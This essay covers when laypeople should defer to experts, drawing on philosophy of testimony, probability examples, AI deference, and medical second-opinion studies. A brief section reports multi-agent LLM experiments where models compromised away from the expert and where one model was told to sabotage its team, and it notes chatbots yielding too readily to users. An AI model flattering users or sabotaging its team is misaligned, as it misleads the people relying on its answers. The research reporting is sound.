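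That evidence mostly favours the medical groups. They have far more members with the relevant training, and health authorities around the world agree with them on the main childhood vaccines. This international agreement is better evidence than the number of American societies on the same side of the lawsuit, since those societies read the same studies and talk to one another. Anyone can also check vaccination's record. The United States reported about half a million measles cases in a typical year before the vaccine arrived in 1963, and declared the disease eliminated in 2000.

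The case is less clear for some individual recommendations. Denmark, for example, vaccinates newborns against hepatitis B only if they are at known risk, so the federal officials are right that countries differ. The medical groups reply that American screening misses some infected mothers. A parent can't wait to see who is right, because a baby infected at birth usually carries the virus for life and may not develop liver disease for decades. She has to rely on credentials and on how openly each side shows its reasoning. The Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent effort to review the evidence, publishes its search methods so that others can examine how it reached its conclusions.

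Some of the disagreement is about values. ACIP's framework for recommendations covers cost, fairness and what people will accept, as well as benefits and harms. Expertise in immunology doesn't settle how to weigh these, and countries with the same evidence could reasonably choose different vaccine schedules. But differences in values don't excuse a committee that gets the benefits and harms wrong.

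The dispute also shows the danger of continuing to trust an institution because of its name. Nguyen, following Philip Nickel, notes that someone who merely memorised from a textbook that egg yolks are unhealthy won't change her mind when the scientific evidence changes. A parent who learned years ago to trust the CDC may have had excellent reasons, including its independent advisers and public reviews of evidence. Those reasons have weakened, though the agency has kept its name and website. According to IDSA Reporter, Demetre Daskalakis, a New York physician, told doctors at a conference to check information on the CDC's website against other sources.

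The societies can't do everything the committee did. The committee's recommendations, once the CDC adopts them, affect what insurers cover, and the committee decides which vaccines poor children get free through a federal programme. The immediate past president of the American College of Physicians called the societies' own guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". So a parent may have good reason to believe her paediatrician about a newly approved vaccine and still find that neither insurance nor the programme covers it.

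## Should an expert's opinion replace your own judgement or be weighed with it?

A parent may trust her paediatrician but doubt, after reading about a vaccine, that her baby needs it. If the paediatrician recommends the vaccine, the parent could set her doubts aside or weigh them with the recommendation. Philosophers who agree that laypeople should usually follow experts still disagree about which she should do.

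### Follow, suspend or think it through

Michael Huemer compares three ways of approaching a controversial public question in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He uses "credulity" to mean finding out what most experts believe and believing it too. Scepticism means giving up at once and suspending judgement. Critical thinking means collecting the arguments from all sides and assessing them yourself, giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts a conclusion. Huemer assumes that you prefer a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one, and that you have no special talent or evidence that the experts lack.

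Few people would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself. Huemer doubts that public controversies are any different, though textbooks usually recommend critical thinking.

Huemer advises following the experts when they agree and suspending judgement when they don't. Suppose they agree, as they do about evolution. If you think the question through and reach the same view, your belief is no more likely to be true than if you had simply followed them. If you come to disagree, you are probably wrong, and if you can't decide, you have probably missed a true belief. When the experts are split, as Huemer thinks they are over gun control, thinking it through may leave you undecided, as you could have been from the start, or it may give you an opinion on a question that better-informed people have failed to settle. How strong the consensus must be depends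 on how much you mind being wrong. Someone who thinks a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good should follow experts only if they are right more than 75% of the time.

He makes two exceptions. You may have to think for yourself about a matter that no expert has discussed, such as a decision in your own life. You may also do better than the experts if you have good reason to believe that many of them haven't tried to assess the evidence fairly. It isn't enough that some experts are biased, because laypeople are biased too.

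One objection is that this advice undermines itself. Most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a reader who deferred to them on this question would reject Huemer's conclusion. Huemer answers that he is writing for philosophers, who are the experts here and have to judge his argument on its merits. If they accept it, they can pass the conclusion on to everyone else. His position is consistent, since he never told experts to defer. But it also means that an ordinary reader has no reason to adopt his rule until philosophers accept it, however good the argument is. Worsnip still describes the claim as controversial, and under Huemer's own rule the reader should suspend judgement where experts are split.

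Another reply is that nobody can reasonably follow experts without thinking critically. The parent has to work out who the experts are, whether they really agree, and whether the same interest has biased them all. Huemer could accept this, because his definition of critical thinking covers only evidence about the question itself. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) draws the distinction Huemer would need, between asking whether human activity is changing the climate and asking whom to trust about it. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) objects to Huemer's definition, arguing that a realistic account of critical thinking allows some reliance on other people's authority.

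The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Huemer's advice is about the first kind of question and the reply is about the second. The reply still has some force, because a person who never practised judging arguments would find it hard to tell a consensus from a petition. She would also usually have to look at some of the experts' arguments to apply Huemer's exception for biased experts.

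### Replacing your own reasons

Huemer also considers a compromise, in which you assess the evidence yourself and then combine your verdict with the experts'. He rejects it because he thinks your verdict should count for very little and you will be tempted to give it more weight.

Linda Zagzebski defends a similar rule on different grounds. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she adapts the preemption thesis from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The thesis is that an authority's belief gives you a reason to share it that replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. Someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth, or to form a belief that survives your own later reflection, by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski wants to show that a person who values governing herself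 can still rationally accept traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church.

When an expert's opinion replaces your own reasons, you still have those reasons. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) retells Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. She still knows that she is in a hurry and can't afford a fine, but she doesn't weigh one against the other.

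The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose you know that you make more mistakes than the authority on some range of questions. If you make up your own mind first and then give the authority's view some extra weight, you will make mistakes as often as the authority does where the extra weight leads you to adopt its view, and as often as before where it doesn't. Raz concludes that you can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

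Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the flashes and red on the others, so they are right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time.

Lackey replies that this argument supports always siding with the authority, which you can do without preemption. You could keep weighing your own reasons and find that the authority's view always outweighs them. This is the total evidence view, on which you weigh an authority's opinion as strong evidence along with everything else you know.

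### An expert who is right 80% of the time

Huemer compares an expert and a layperson to two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you can use only one, you should use the more accurate device. But the parent can use both, since she has the paediatrician's opinion as well as her own.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that her mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. The expert says yes and she leans towards no. The probability that the answer is yes is

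(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%.

If she leans towards yes too, it is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 86%.

Either way, the expert's answer is more likely to be right. If she weighs the two opinions correctly, her confidence will change, but she will always reach his verdict and be right 80% of the time, just as if she had ignored her own opinion.

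But she may not weigh them correctly. The table shows what happens if she is right 60% of the time but overrates herself.

| How often she thinks she is right | Her confidence in the expert's answer when they disagree | Whose answer she accepts | How often she is actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | The expert's | 80% |
| 75% | 57% | The expert's | 80% |
| 85% | 41% | Her own | 60% |
| 95% | 17% | Her own | 60% |

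A moderate overestimate of her own reliability only distorts her confidence. But if she thinks she is more reliable than the expert, she overrules him whenever they disagree, and his opinion no longer improves her accuracy. This is the best argument for preemption. If all she wants is the right answer to a yes-or-no question, she loses nothing by ignoring her own opinion, and she avoids a mistake that would lower her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

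But confidence often matters too. Suppose the parent gains £100 if she acts on a right answer and loses £300 if she acts on a wrong one, so she should act only if she is more than 75% sure. If she always acts on the expert's word, she gains £20 on average. If she acts only when they agree, she gains £24, because she avoids the cases in which the expert is only 73% likely to be right. This £4 benefit is small, and a parent who wrongly thought she was right 95% of the time would act on her own answer whenever they disagreed and lose £60 on average. If they disagree, she could also ask more questions, which might be worth far more than £4.

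Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption also has problematic results when the layperson and the expert already agree. On these figures, their agreement should make her 86% sure, but if the expert's opinion replaces hers, she stays at 80%. She would also have to stop relying on her own reasons just after learning that someone better informed had reached the same conclusion.

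### Advice that sounds absurd

These figures are based on the assumption that she is equally reliable on every question. But she may be little better than chance on most questions and almost certain to be right on a few. If she can tell which are which, she will sometimes reject the expert's verdict when she weighs it correctly against her own. Lackey makes this point against Raz, arguing that you will do better if you follow an authority except when you know he is wrong than if you follow him every time.

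Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour, for life. She says you may stop regarding him as an authority, but his advice replaces your own judgement as long as you think he is the better guide. Lackey objects that you can discover he has lost his authority only by comparing his advice with what you already know, which is weighing evidence. It is also unclear what you should do when two authorities contradict each other if you can't weigh one against the other.

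The objection is more troubling when people still regard someone as an authority. Suppose a pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. On Zagzebski's account, a member who still judges him to be the best guide on moral questions would be rational to believe this, despite all her own evidence about women. Someone raised among white supremacists might likewise judge, after sincere reflection, that her beliefs are more likely to survive reflection if she follows the group, because the group shaped the beliefs she reflects with. If she later rejects her authorities, she will have little evidence of her own, since she had no reason to collect any.

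The total evidence view only partly helps a member of the corrupt community, because most of her evidence also came from the group. The corrupt community is mainly a problem for Zagzebski's account of how someone becomes an authority. But preemption makes the problem worse, because under it the member should give no weight to the outside evidence that does reach her.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails. If an expert's opinion has reduced the weight of your reasons to zero, you can't use those reasons to dismiss the expert. Similarly, once you learn that red light is shining on some widgets, repeatedly seeing them as red gives you no reason to think the light is white.

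Grundmann's solution is that an expert's opinion replaces only your reasons within his field, and only those he has presumably considered already. If a doctor says that you aren't in pain, you can reject this because you can feel your pain and he can't. If a psychologist tells you that there are no experts, you can't accept this on her authority, because she would have none if it were true. A patient may still rely on a symptom she has noticed if her doctor doesn't know about it.

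Grundmann thinks a statement within an expert's field may be true even if it sounds absurd. A student who has just begun logic should believe his instructor when she is in a hurry and tells him an argument is valid, even if he is sure it is invalid. Similarly, if you made a rope lying tightly around the equator 12 metres longer and raised it evenly, most people would expect it to hardly leave the ground, but the gap would be 12 / 2π, or about 1.9 metres.

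Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* gives the underlying argument for this kind of preemption, which is that an authority's belief acts as an undercutting defeater. It gives a layperson a reason to adopt the belief and a reason to think that somebody has already evaluated her evidence better than she can. Grundmann's example is Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had the same experience and took it into account, so she would be counting it twice if she added it to his verdict.

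That is convincing about Sara, whose everyday experience would be the same whether or not Einstein was right. But a layperson's opinion can still count for something when the expert has seen all her evidence. If a teacher and a pupil add up the same column of figures and get different totals, the teacher is probably right, but the pupil's answer is some reason to check, because people make slips independently. The pupil's answer would carry no weight only if she were just as likely to give it whether or not the teacher had made a mistake. In the 80% and 60% example, the layperson is more likely to disagree when the expert is wrong, so her disagreement lowers the probability that the expert is right to 73%.

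A careful supporter of the total evidence view can therefore agree with Grundmann about Sara, since weighing evidence correctly sometimes means giving it no weight. The two still disagree about the pupil, and about how often experts are wrong when they sound absurd. Suppose an expert answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, and a layperson overrules him only on the 25 answers that seem absurd to her. If he is wrong about 20 of these, she gets 815 right. If he is wrong about only 5, she gets 785. Her policy works for doses of medicine, where a misplaced decimal point is a familiar error, but probably not for modern physics. Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is stronger against one expert than against a consensus, because it is hard to imagine nearly all the experts in a field saying something both absurd and false.

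Another objection concerns experts who exploit people's trust. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* argues that such experts are a problem for both the original preemption thesis and its later versions. Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team, sexually abused patients for years while telling them that it was treatment. A patient who let his word replace her own sense that something was wrong would have lost the evidence she most needed. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower preemption thesis, which allows people to rationally disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. Those cases would have to include a patient's suspicions about what her doctor is doing to her, even when he gives a medical reason for it.

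Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, as jurors do. Jurors weigh what experts from both sides say, and no judge tells them that an expert's word replaces the rest of the evidence. Lackey also thinks experts should be able to answer questions about what they assert. In one example, Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague who only had time to tell her the diagnosis, not the reasons for it. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't explain it or respond if the patient challenges it.

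This is good advice for consulting a doctor. It is less helpful when experts disagree, although Lackey says it helps there too. She argues that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one listens and explains things clearly. Those qualities make an expert a more useful adviser, but a quack may also have them.

### What everyone loses if everyone defers

The patient and the parent each want to know what is true, but a community also needs someone to discover when the experts are mistaken. Worsnip notes that many philosophers, following Mill, think societies are better at finding the truth when some people are willing to challenge the accepted view. He also notes that people who always defer may never develop the skills they would need to stop deferring.

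Suppose a published study contains a hidden mistake and each scientist who checks it has a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 scientists check the study independently, the chance that at least one finds the mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only five check it and the others take their word for it, the chance is about 5%. Yet each scientist will almost certainly find nothing, so one who cares only about the accuracy of her own beliefs has little reason to check.

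In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén argues for independent thinking on the grounds that it benefits other people. If thousands of climate scientists had accepted that human activity was warming the climate only because a few powerful colleagues said so, their agreement would add nothing to the evidence those colleagues' opinions already provided, just as a guru's followers add nothing by agreeing with the guru. The actual consensus is much better evidence because many climate scientists have assessed the question themselves. The jury theorem, a result about majority votes, depends on the same kind of independence.

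The argument applies only to people whom others consult as experts. Laypeople can benefit from a reliable consensus only if they defer to it, so Dellsén thinks they should.

Dellsén is less convinced that disagreement itself helps people find the truth. Two independent thinkers who disagree can split a whole community if everyone else follows one or the other, so widespread disagreement doesn't require much independent thought. Disagreement can also waste effort. In late nineteenth-century Germany, followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering argued for decades about human vision, and neither camp seriously considered theories that combined the two views. The quarrel ended only when Hering and his most enthusiastic followers reached the end of their careers. We can't know how much faster the field would have progressed without the quarrel, but it shows that disagreement doesn't always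 help. Mill's supporters need only the weaker claim that a community finds more mistakes if somebody is looking for them.

Matheson also doubts that one novice's inquiry will help society answer a question experts have already studied. He thinks the novice herself has more to gain. Dana, for example, first accepts a rule of logic because her professor says it is valid, then works through it and sees why. Bill believes butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. If he later hears that certain studies were flawed, he can't tell whether his source relied on them, but someone who had looked at the evidence could. Even Carl, who works through the climate data but can't follow the statistics, may learn what the debate is about and how little he understands.

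Dellsén denies that understanding requires thinking for oneself. A pupil can learn how the parts of a model of an epidemic fit together while accepting everything her teacher says. Dellsén's disagreement with Matheson is mostly about words. Matheson uses "thinking for yourself" to mean engaging with the reasons for a claim, while Dellsén uses it to mean judging whether the claim is true and making up your mind on that basis. Dana engages with the reasons, and both could agree that she gained something by doing so.

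Matheson opposes only mere deference, in which a person accepts the answer and never looks at the reasons. Someone can believe the experts and still study their arguments. This distinction also removes much of the conflict between the individual and the community. A scientist can check a colleague's result, publish her doubts and still think that the consensus is more likely to be right than she is. It may even be important that she reports her own assessment separately, because if she first adjusts it towards the consensus, people who count her as an independent supporter will be misled.

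Worsnip points out that even if deference harms the community in the long run, that may not make it irrational for one person to defer once, especially if nobody will copy her. That seems right about belief. The parent doesn't have to doubt her paediatrician for the sake of science, though a paediatrician who reviews vaccine trials shouldn't just repeat what her colleagues think.

### When the authority is an AI system

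*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field. Lange thinks some of these systems qualify as authorities, but argues that users should weigh their outputs alongside their own reasons rather than replace those reasons.

Lange argues that AI makes the standard objections to preemption stronger. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so its users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. Systems that select what people read can also trap them in a distorted picture without their noticing. And if a doctor drops her own reasoning and accepts an output that comes with no reasons, she no longer has a basis for understanding the diagnosis. Lange adds that AI lacks the signs, such as hesitation, by which people recognise a failing expert. This is too broad, because many current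 models express doubt and display their reasoning, but neither reliably shows whether the answer is right.

Lange then states a rule. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making certain errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
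- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

This default is very close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also withdraws an expert's authority outside the expert's field and lets people use reasons the expert hasn't considered. Suppose a radiologist who is right 60% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 80% of the time, and none of the four conditions holds. Grundmann and Lange would both have her accept the system's answer, but they differ about how sure of it she should be. If the answer replaces her own reasons, she should be 80% sure. If it is weighed with them, and her errors are independent of the system's, she should be 73% sure and might order another scan. Lange's rule covers only whether to defer, so it doesn't capture this difference in confidence, which is what separates the two views.

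*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some softened versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain it, but only when one of the conditions holds. In the radiologist case, the rule would require her to give in.

The fourth condition is likely to matter most in practice. For example, a doctor may know that her patient has stopped taking a drug that is still on the record. If she isn't sure what the system considered, Lange suggests giving it the new information and asking again. This works well when the system weighs the information properly, but many chatbots agree too readily with users, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the new information justified the change.

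Lange also hopes the rule will keep human experts in practice, because they have to watch for the four conditions, but this may not be enough. A radiologist can check whether a system's validation covers children without ever reading a scan herself, and after some years she might no longer notice a recurring error. She would keep her skill better if she wrote down her own reading before seeing the system's. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for being an authority, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

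### Teams that don't use their best member

AI systems now also take advice from one another. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI models could do as well as its best member. In most experiments, four models each gave their own answer, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the problems came from research on human teams. In one, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. In another, the team is adrift at sea. In a third, the team ranks candidates for student president, and the information all members share points to the wrong order. The researchers gave one model in each team all the expert information. Even when they told its teammates which model was the expert, the teams' errors were 82% larger than the expert's on the moon task, 59% larger on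 the sea task and 74% larger on the election task. Identifying the expert made no clear difference on the first two tasks. Human teams generally match their best member once they know who it is.

These teams used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also assembled teams from a wider range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 problems from each of five standard tests. In these teams, the expert might be a different model on each problem.

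| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one member is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
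| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that the teams in the third column fell short of the last column by between 6.3% and 41.1%. The last column is a ceiling they could reach only by always picking a member with the right answer. Teams that didn't know who the expert was did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and much worse on MATH-500. Teams that did know beat the best single model on four of the five, though with 100 problems a gap of a few points could be chance.

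The tip was unusually good, however, because the researchers named as expert a model that had done best on that particular problem, which nobody could know in ordinary use. A team that adopted the named model's answer should have come close to the score in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, informed teams scored 36% when they could have scored about 47%, because they kept discussing questions they should have left to one member.

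The transcripts suggest this happened because teams compromised with their expert instead of deferring. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert explained that the team would be on the sunlit side with heated spacesuits, and refused to move the portable heater up the list. Another model praised the expert's points, then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. The researchers used an AI model to classify such remarks, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with it 94% of the time. On the moon and election tasks, teams whose members deferred more had smaller errors, and teams that compromised more had larger ones. The sea task showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Larger teams also did worse compared with their expert. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this.

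They describe the contrast as one between preemption and weighing evidence, and the results do favour deference over splitting the difference, as these teams did. But splitting the difference is a poor way to weigh evidence. The total evidence view also gives almost all the weight to a member who has the official answers when the others are guessing. The teams gave the less reliable opinions too much weight, a mistake like that of the layperson who rates herself at 85%.

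Compromise did protect the teams against sabotage. When the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage its team, the other models did hardly any worse. As an invented example, suppose a team that defers completely to its supposed expert makes no error if the expert is genuine and an error of 20 if it is a saboteur, while a team that compromises makes an error of 8 either way. Deferring then gives a lower average error only if the supposed expert is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

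## What does a second opinion add?

The AI models in those teams heard one another's answers before they voted. A patient who consults two doctors can keep each from hearing the other's opinion until both have made up their minds. How much she learns from the second doctor depends on whether she does this and on whether the two would have made the same mistakes anyway.

Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

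0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

Now suppose the second doctor repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges independently the rest of the time. He is still right 80% of the time, but the two are now both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%, so when they agree, the answer is only 86% likely to be right. If he always repeats the first answer, that figure falls to 80%, the same as with one doctor, so the patient learns nothing from the second appointment.

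The patient may not notice the copying, because it makes doctors agree more often. The independent doctors agree in 68% of cases. Agreement rises to 84% when the second doctor copies the first half the time, and to 100% when he always copies. A patient who judged second opinions by how often they reassured her would prefer the doctor who always copies.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

If she asks three independent doctors and follows the majority, she will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote between two answers, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

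Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is more than one half (and less than 1), this probability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. If p is less than one half, it falls towards zero.

| Number of doctors | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 80% of the time, but 1 case in 10 misleads them all |
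|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 35% | 87% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% | 25% | 90% |
| 101 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 2% | 90% |

In the last column, every doctor gets the same one case in ten wrong because it looks so much like another disease, and their errors in the other cases are independent. The majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many doctors the patient consults. When two of them agree, they are right about 86% of the time, the same as the pair in which one doctor copies half the answers, even though these doctors may never have spoken to each other.

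Doctors can share an error because they learned from the same textbook or looked at the same faulty scan. Two pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) who read the same slide can't discover that the biopsy needle missed the tumour. A patient in 1700 could have asked a hundred physicians about bloodletting and heard much the same answer from most of them.

### How often second opinions change something

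The Mayo Clinic has publicised the finding that as many as 88% of patients who come to it for a second opinion receive a new or refined diagnosis. James Naessens and colleagues examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care clinics had referred to its general internal medicine division in Rochester, Minnesota, in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis confirmed the original one in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and differed completely from it in 21%.

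Only the last group clearly suggests that the first clinician was mistaken. If a family doctor refers someone with "joint pain" and the specialist diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis, the referral has worked as intended. The patients were also ones whose clinicians wanted help, so the 21% doesn't show how often primary care diagnoses are wrong in general.

Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, looked at treatment as well as diagnosis. They studied 120 patients who had a documented treatment plan from an outside doctor and had sought a second opinion at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York. There were 30 patients for each of four confirmed or suspected cancers: colorectal, head and neck, lung, and myeloma (a blood cancer). Pairs of specialists from the centre judged whether the second opinion had changed the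 plan in a way that should affect the patient's health.

The reviewers expected 42 patients to benefit. In 29 of these cases the centre had confirmed the diagnosis and changed only the treatment. The new plan reduced or removed surgery for 21 patients and added or extended it for 6, and 9 patients went from treatment to observation. The reviewers expected all 42 to have fewer or milder complications in the short or long term, but only 11 to have a better prognosis. They expected two patients to do worse. One had switched to what the reviewers considered an inferior chemotherapy regimen, and the other needed a transfusion after the tumour bled during the delay for the second opinion.

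Reviews of pathology alone usually find far fewer important changes. Farooq, Abdelkader and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review*, counted the disagreements in a year of cases that their hospital re-read. *Second-opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism that helps reduce error* did the same for a month of cancer consultations, and *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* used a random sample. Binmadi, Alhindi and colleagues (2023), in *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, studied mouth and jaw samples that other clinics sent to specialists in Saudi Arabia.

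| Review | Cases re-read | Number | Important disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farooq and colleagues | All second-opinion cases in 2018 | 4,239 | 1% changed the patient's management |
| *Second-opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism that helps reduce error* | All patients seeking a consultation in September 2011 | 2,718 | 6.2% could have affected care |
| *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* | Random sample of breast cancer referrals | 93 | 11% had a clinical impact |
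| Binmadi and colleagues | Mouth and jaw samples, mostly from clinicians who wanted the diagnosis checked | 138 | 43% would change treatment or prognosis |

Much of this range reflects which cases the pathologists re-read. A hospital that re-reads every slide mostly sees straightforward ones, whereas a surgeon who asks for a specialist's view often has reason to doubt the first report. Binmadi and colleagues say that such referrals may have inflated their figure. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, cites a study of 684 men with prostate biopsies. The second opinion changed the diagnosis 41% of the time when a urologist had asked for it and 25% of the time when the patient had.

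The selection of cases can also lower the rate at which second opinions change management. *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions* found that re-reading slides from a partner hospital changed management for only 5% of head and neck patients. But the partner was already sending its difficult slides for review separately, so the figure is probably too low.

The rate of disagreement also varies by part of the body. Farooq and colleagues found disagreement in 15.3% of thyroid needle samples but 3% of chest samples. The rate also depends on how disagreement is defined, since theirs rises from 1% to 4.7% if we include major disagreements that made no difference to management. A patient with a rare jaw tumour therefore has a much better reason to want her slides re-read than someone with a common cancer and a clear report. Even so, a 1% chance of changing the treatment may justify re-reading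 a slide before a major operation.

### A changed diagnosis may not be a corrected one

These studies mostly count changes, and a change does not necessarily correct a mistake. Binmadi and colleagues treated the second opinion as the definitive diagnosis wherever it seriously disagreed with the first. Their specialists were probably right more often than the general pathologists who had made most of the original diagnoses, but the study could not show how often.

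Suppose two pathologists each classify 90% of samples correctly as malignant or benign, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of samples, and the first will be right in half of those. A hospital that always adopted the second reading would change 18% of its diagnoses without becoming more accurate. If the second pathologist were right 95% of the time, adopting her readings would change 14% of the diagnoses, and about two thirds of those changes would be corrections and the rest new mistakes.

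Consulting better experts does not remove the problem. In an American study of breast biopsies, 115 practising pathologists matched an expert panel's reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. The panel's own three members agreed only 75% of the time, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Agreement between pathologists on interpretation of breast biopsies*. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* used the same pathologists' readings to model biopsies across the United States, and estimated that 92.2% would get a diagnosis matching the reference without a second opinion.

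Whether a second opinion leads to more or less surgery can depend on whom the patient asks. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, second opinions mostly reduced surgery. Jahanzeb reports a survey of prostate cancer patients and their urologists in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, even though some of the men had low-risk disease. Perhaps men who wanted surgery were more likely to see a second urologist. But the idea that second opinions correct a general tendency to operate too much can't explain both findings.

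Judging first opinions against treatment guidelines is fairer than judging them against second opinions, because it doesn't assume the first doctor is wrong whenever the second disagrees. Among 164 German patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 35% of first recommendations did not comply with the guidelines, according to Jahanzeb's review. However, a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient.

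### Whether patients end up better off

Researchers could test whether second opinions improve health by offering them to a random half of a group of patients and following everyone for several years. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 33 studies, found no such trials. All the studies were observational and had no control patients. None hid from the people assessing outcomes which patients had received a second opinion, none looked for unintended consequences, and none measured cost-effectiveness.

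The Memorial Sloan Kettering study has a similar gap, because its reviewers deliberately did not look up what happened to the patients. Instead, they judged how the change of plan would probably affect a generic patient in the same situation. This avoids mistaking one patient's luck for good advice, but the reviewers worked at the hospital whose opinions they were judging. Each pair of reviewers agreed almost perfectly about which treatment changes mattered, but colleagues with the same training might agree that closely even if they shared a bias.

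Greenfield and colleagues say that disagreements had a potentially major impact in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a Dutch study of 188 lung cancer patients, in which 53 of 91 disagreements were potentially major. Jahanzeb gives the share of all the patients who had such a disagreement, which is about 28%. Anyone deciding whether to seek a second opinion needs the 28% figure, because she doesn't yet know whether her doctors will disagree.

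Patients usually like second opinions. In an Israeli survey included in Greenfield's review, 84% were satisfied and 91% preferred the second opinion to the first. But people may prefer a doctor who listens longer or offers more hope, whether or not the advice is better. In another study, neurology patients were no more satisfied two years later than they had been before the second consultation.

Jahanzeb's review, published in July 2026, covers 60 publications on cancer but finds few studies of cost-effectiveness. It cites an earlier review in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases. Jahanzeb's review can't narrow that range because it is not systematic and does not pool the numbers. At the Mayo Clinic, patients whose diagnosis changed completely had significantly higher diagnostic costs than the others, but nobody compared those costs with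 the cost of leaving the wrong diagnosis in place.

Access is also uneven. In American and Australian studies, people without health insurance were much less likely to get a second opinion. If they also tend to get worse first opinions, the patients who would gain most are underrepresented in the research.

### What the second doctor knows about the first

Doctors who give second opinions usually know what the first doctor concluded. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 149 skin pathologists to test how this knowledge affects the second diagnosis. Each pathologist read 18 biopsies from a pool of 90 that ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they read the same 18 again without being told they had seen them before.

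The researchers now showed the readers another qualified pathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies. This diagnosis was always more or less severe than the reader's own first one. For the remaining biopsies, the researchers told the readers that no earlier diagnosis was available. They needed this comparison because pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide even without seeing another diagnosis.

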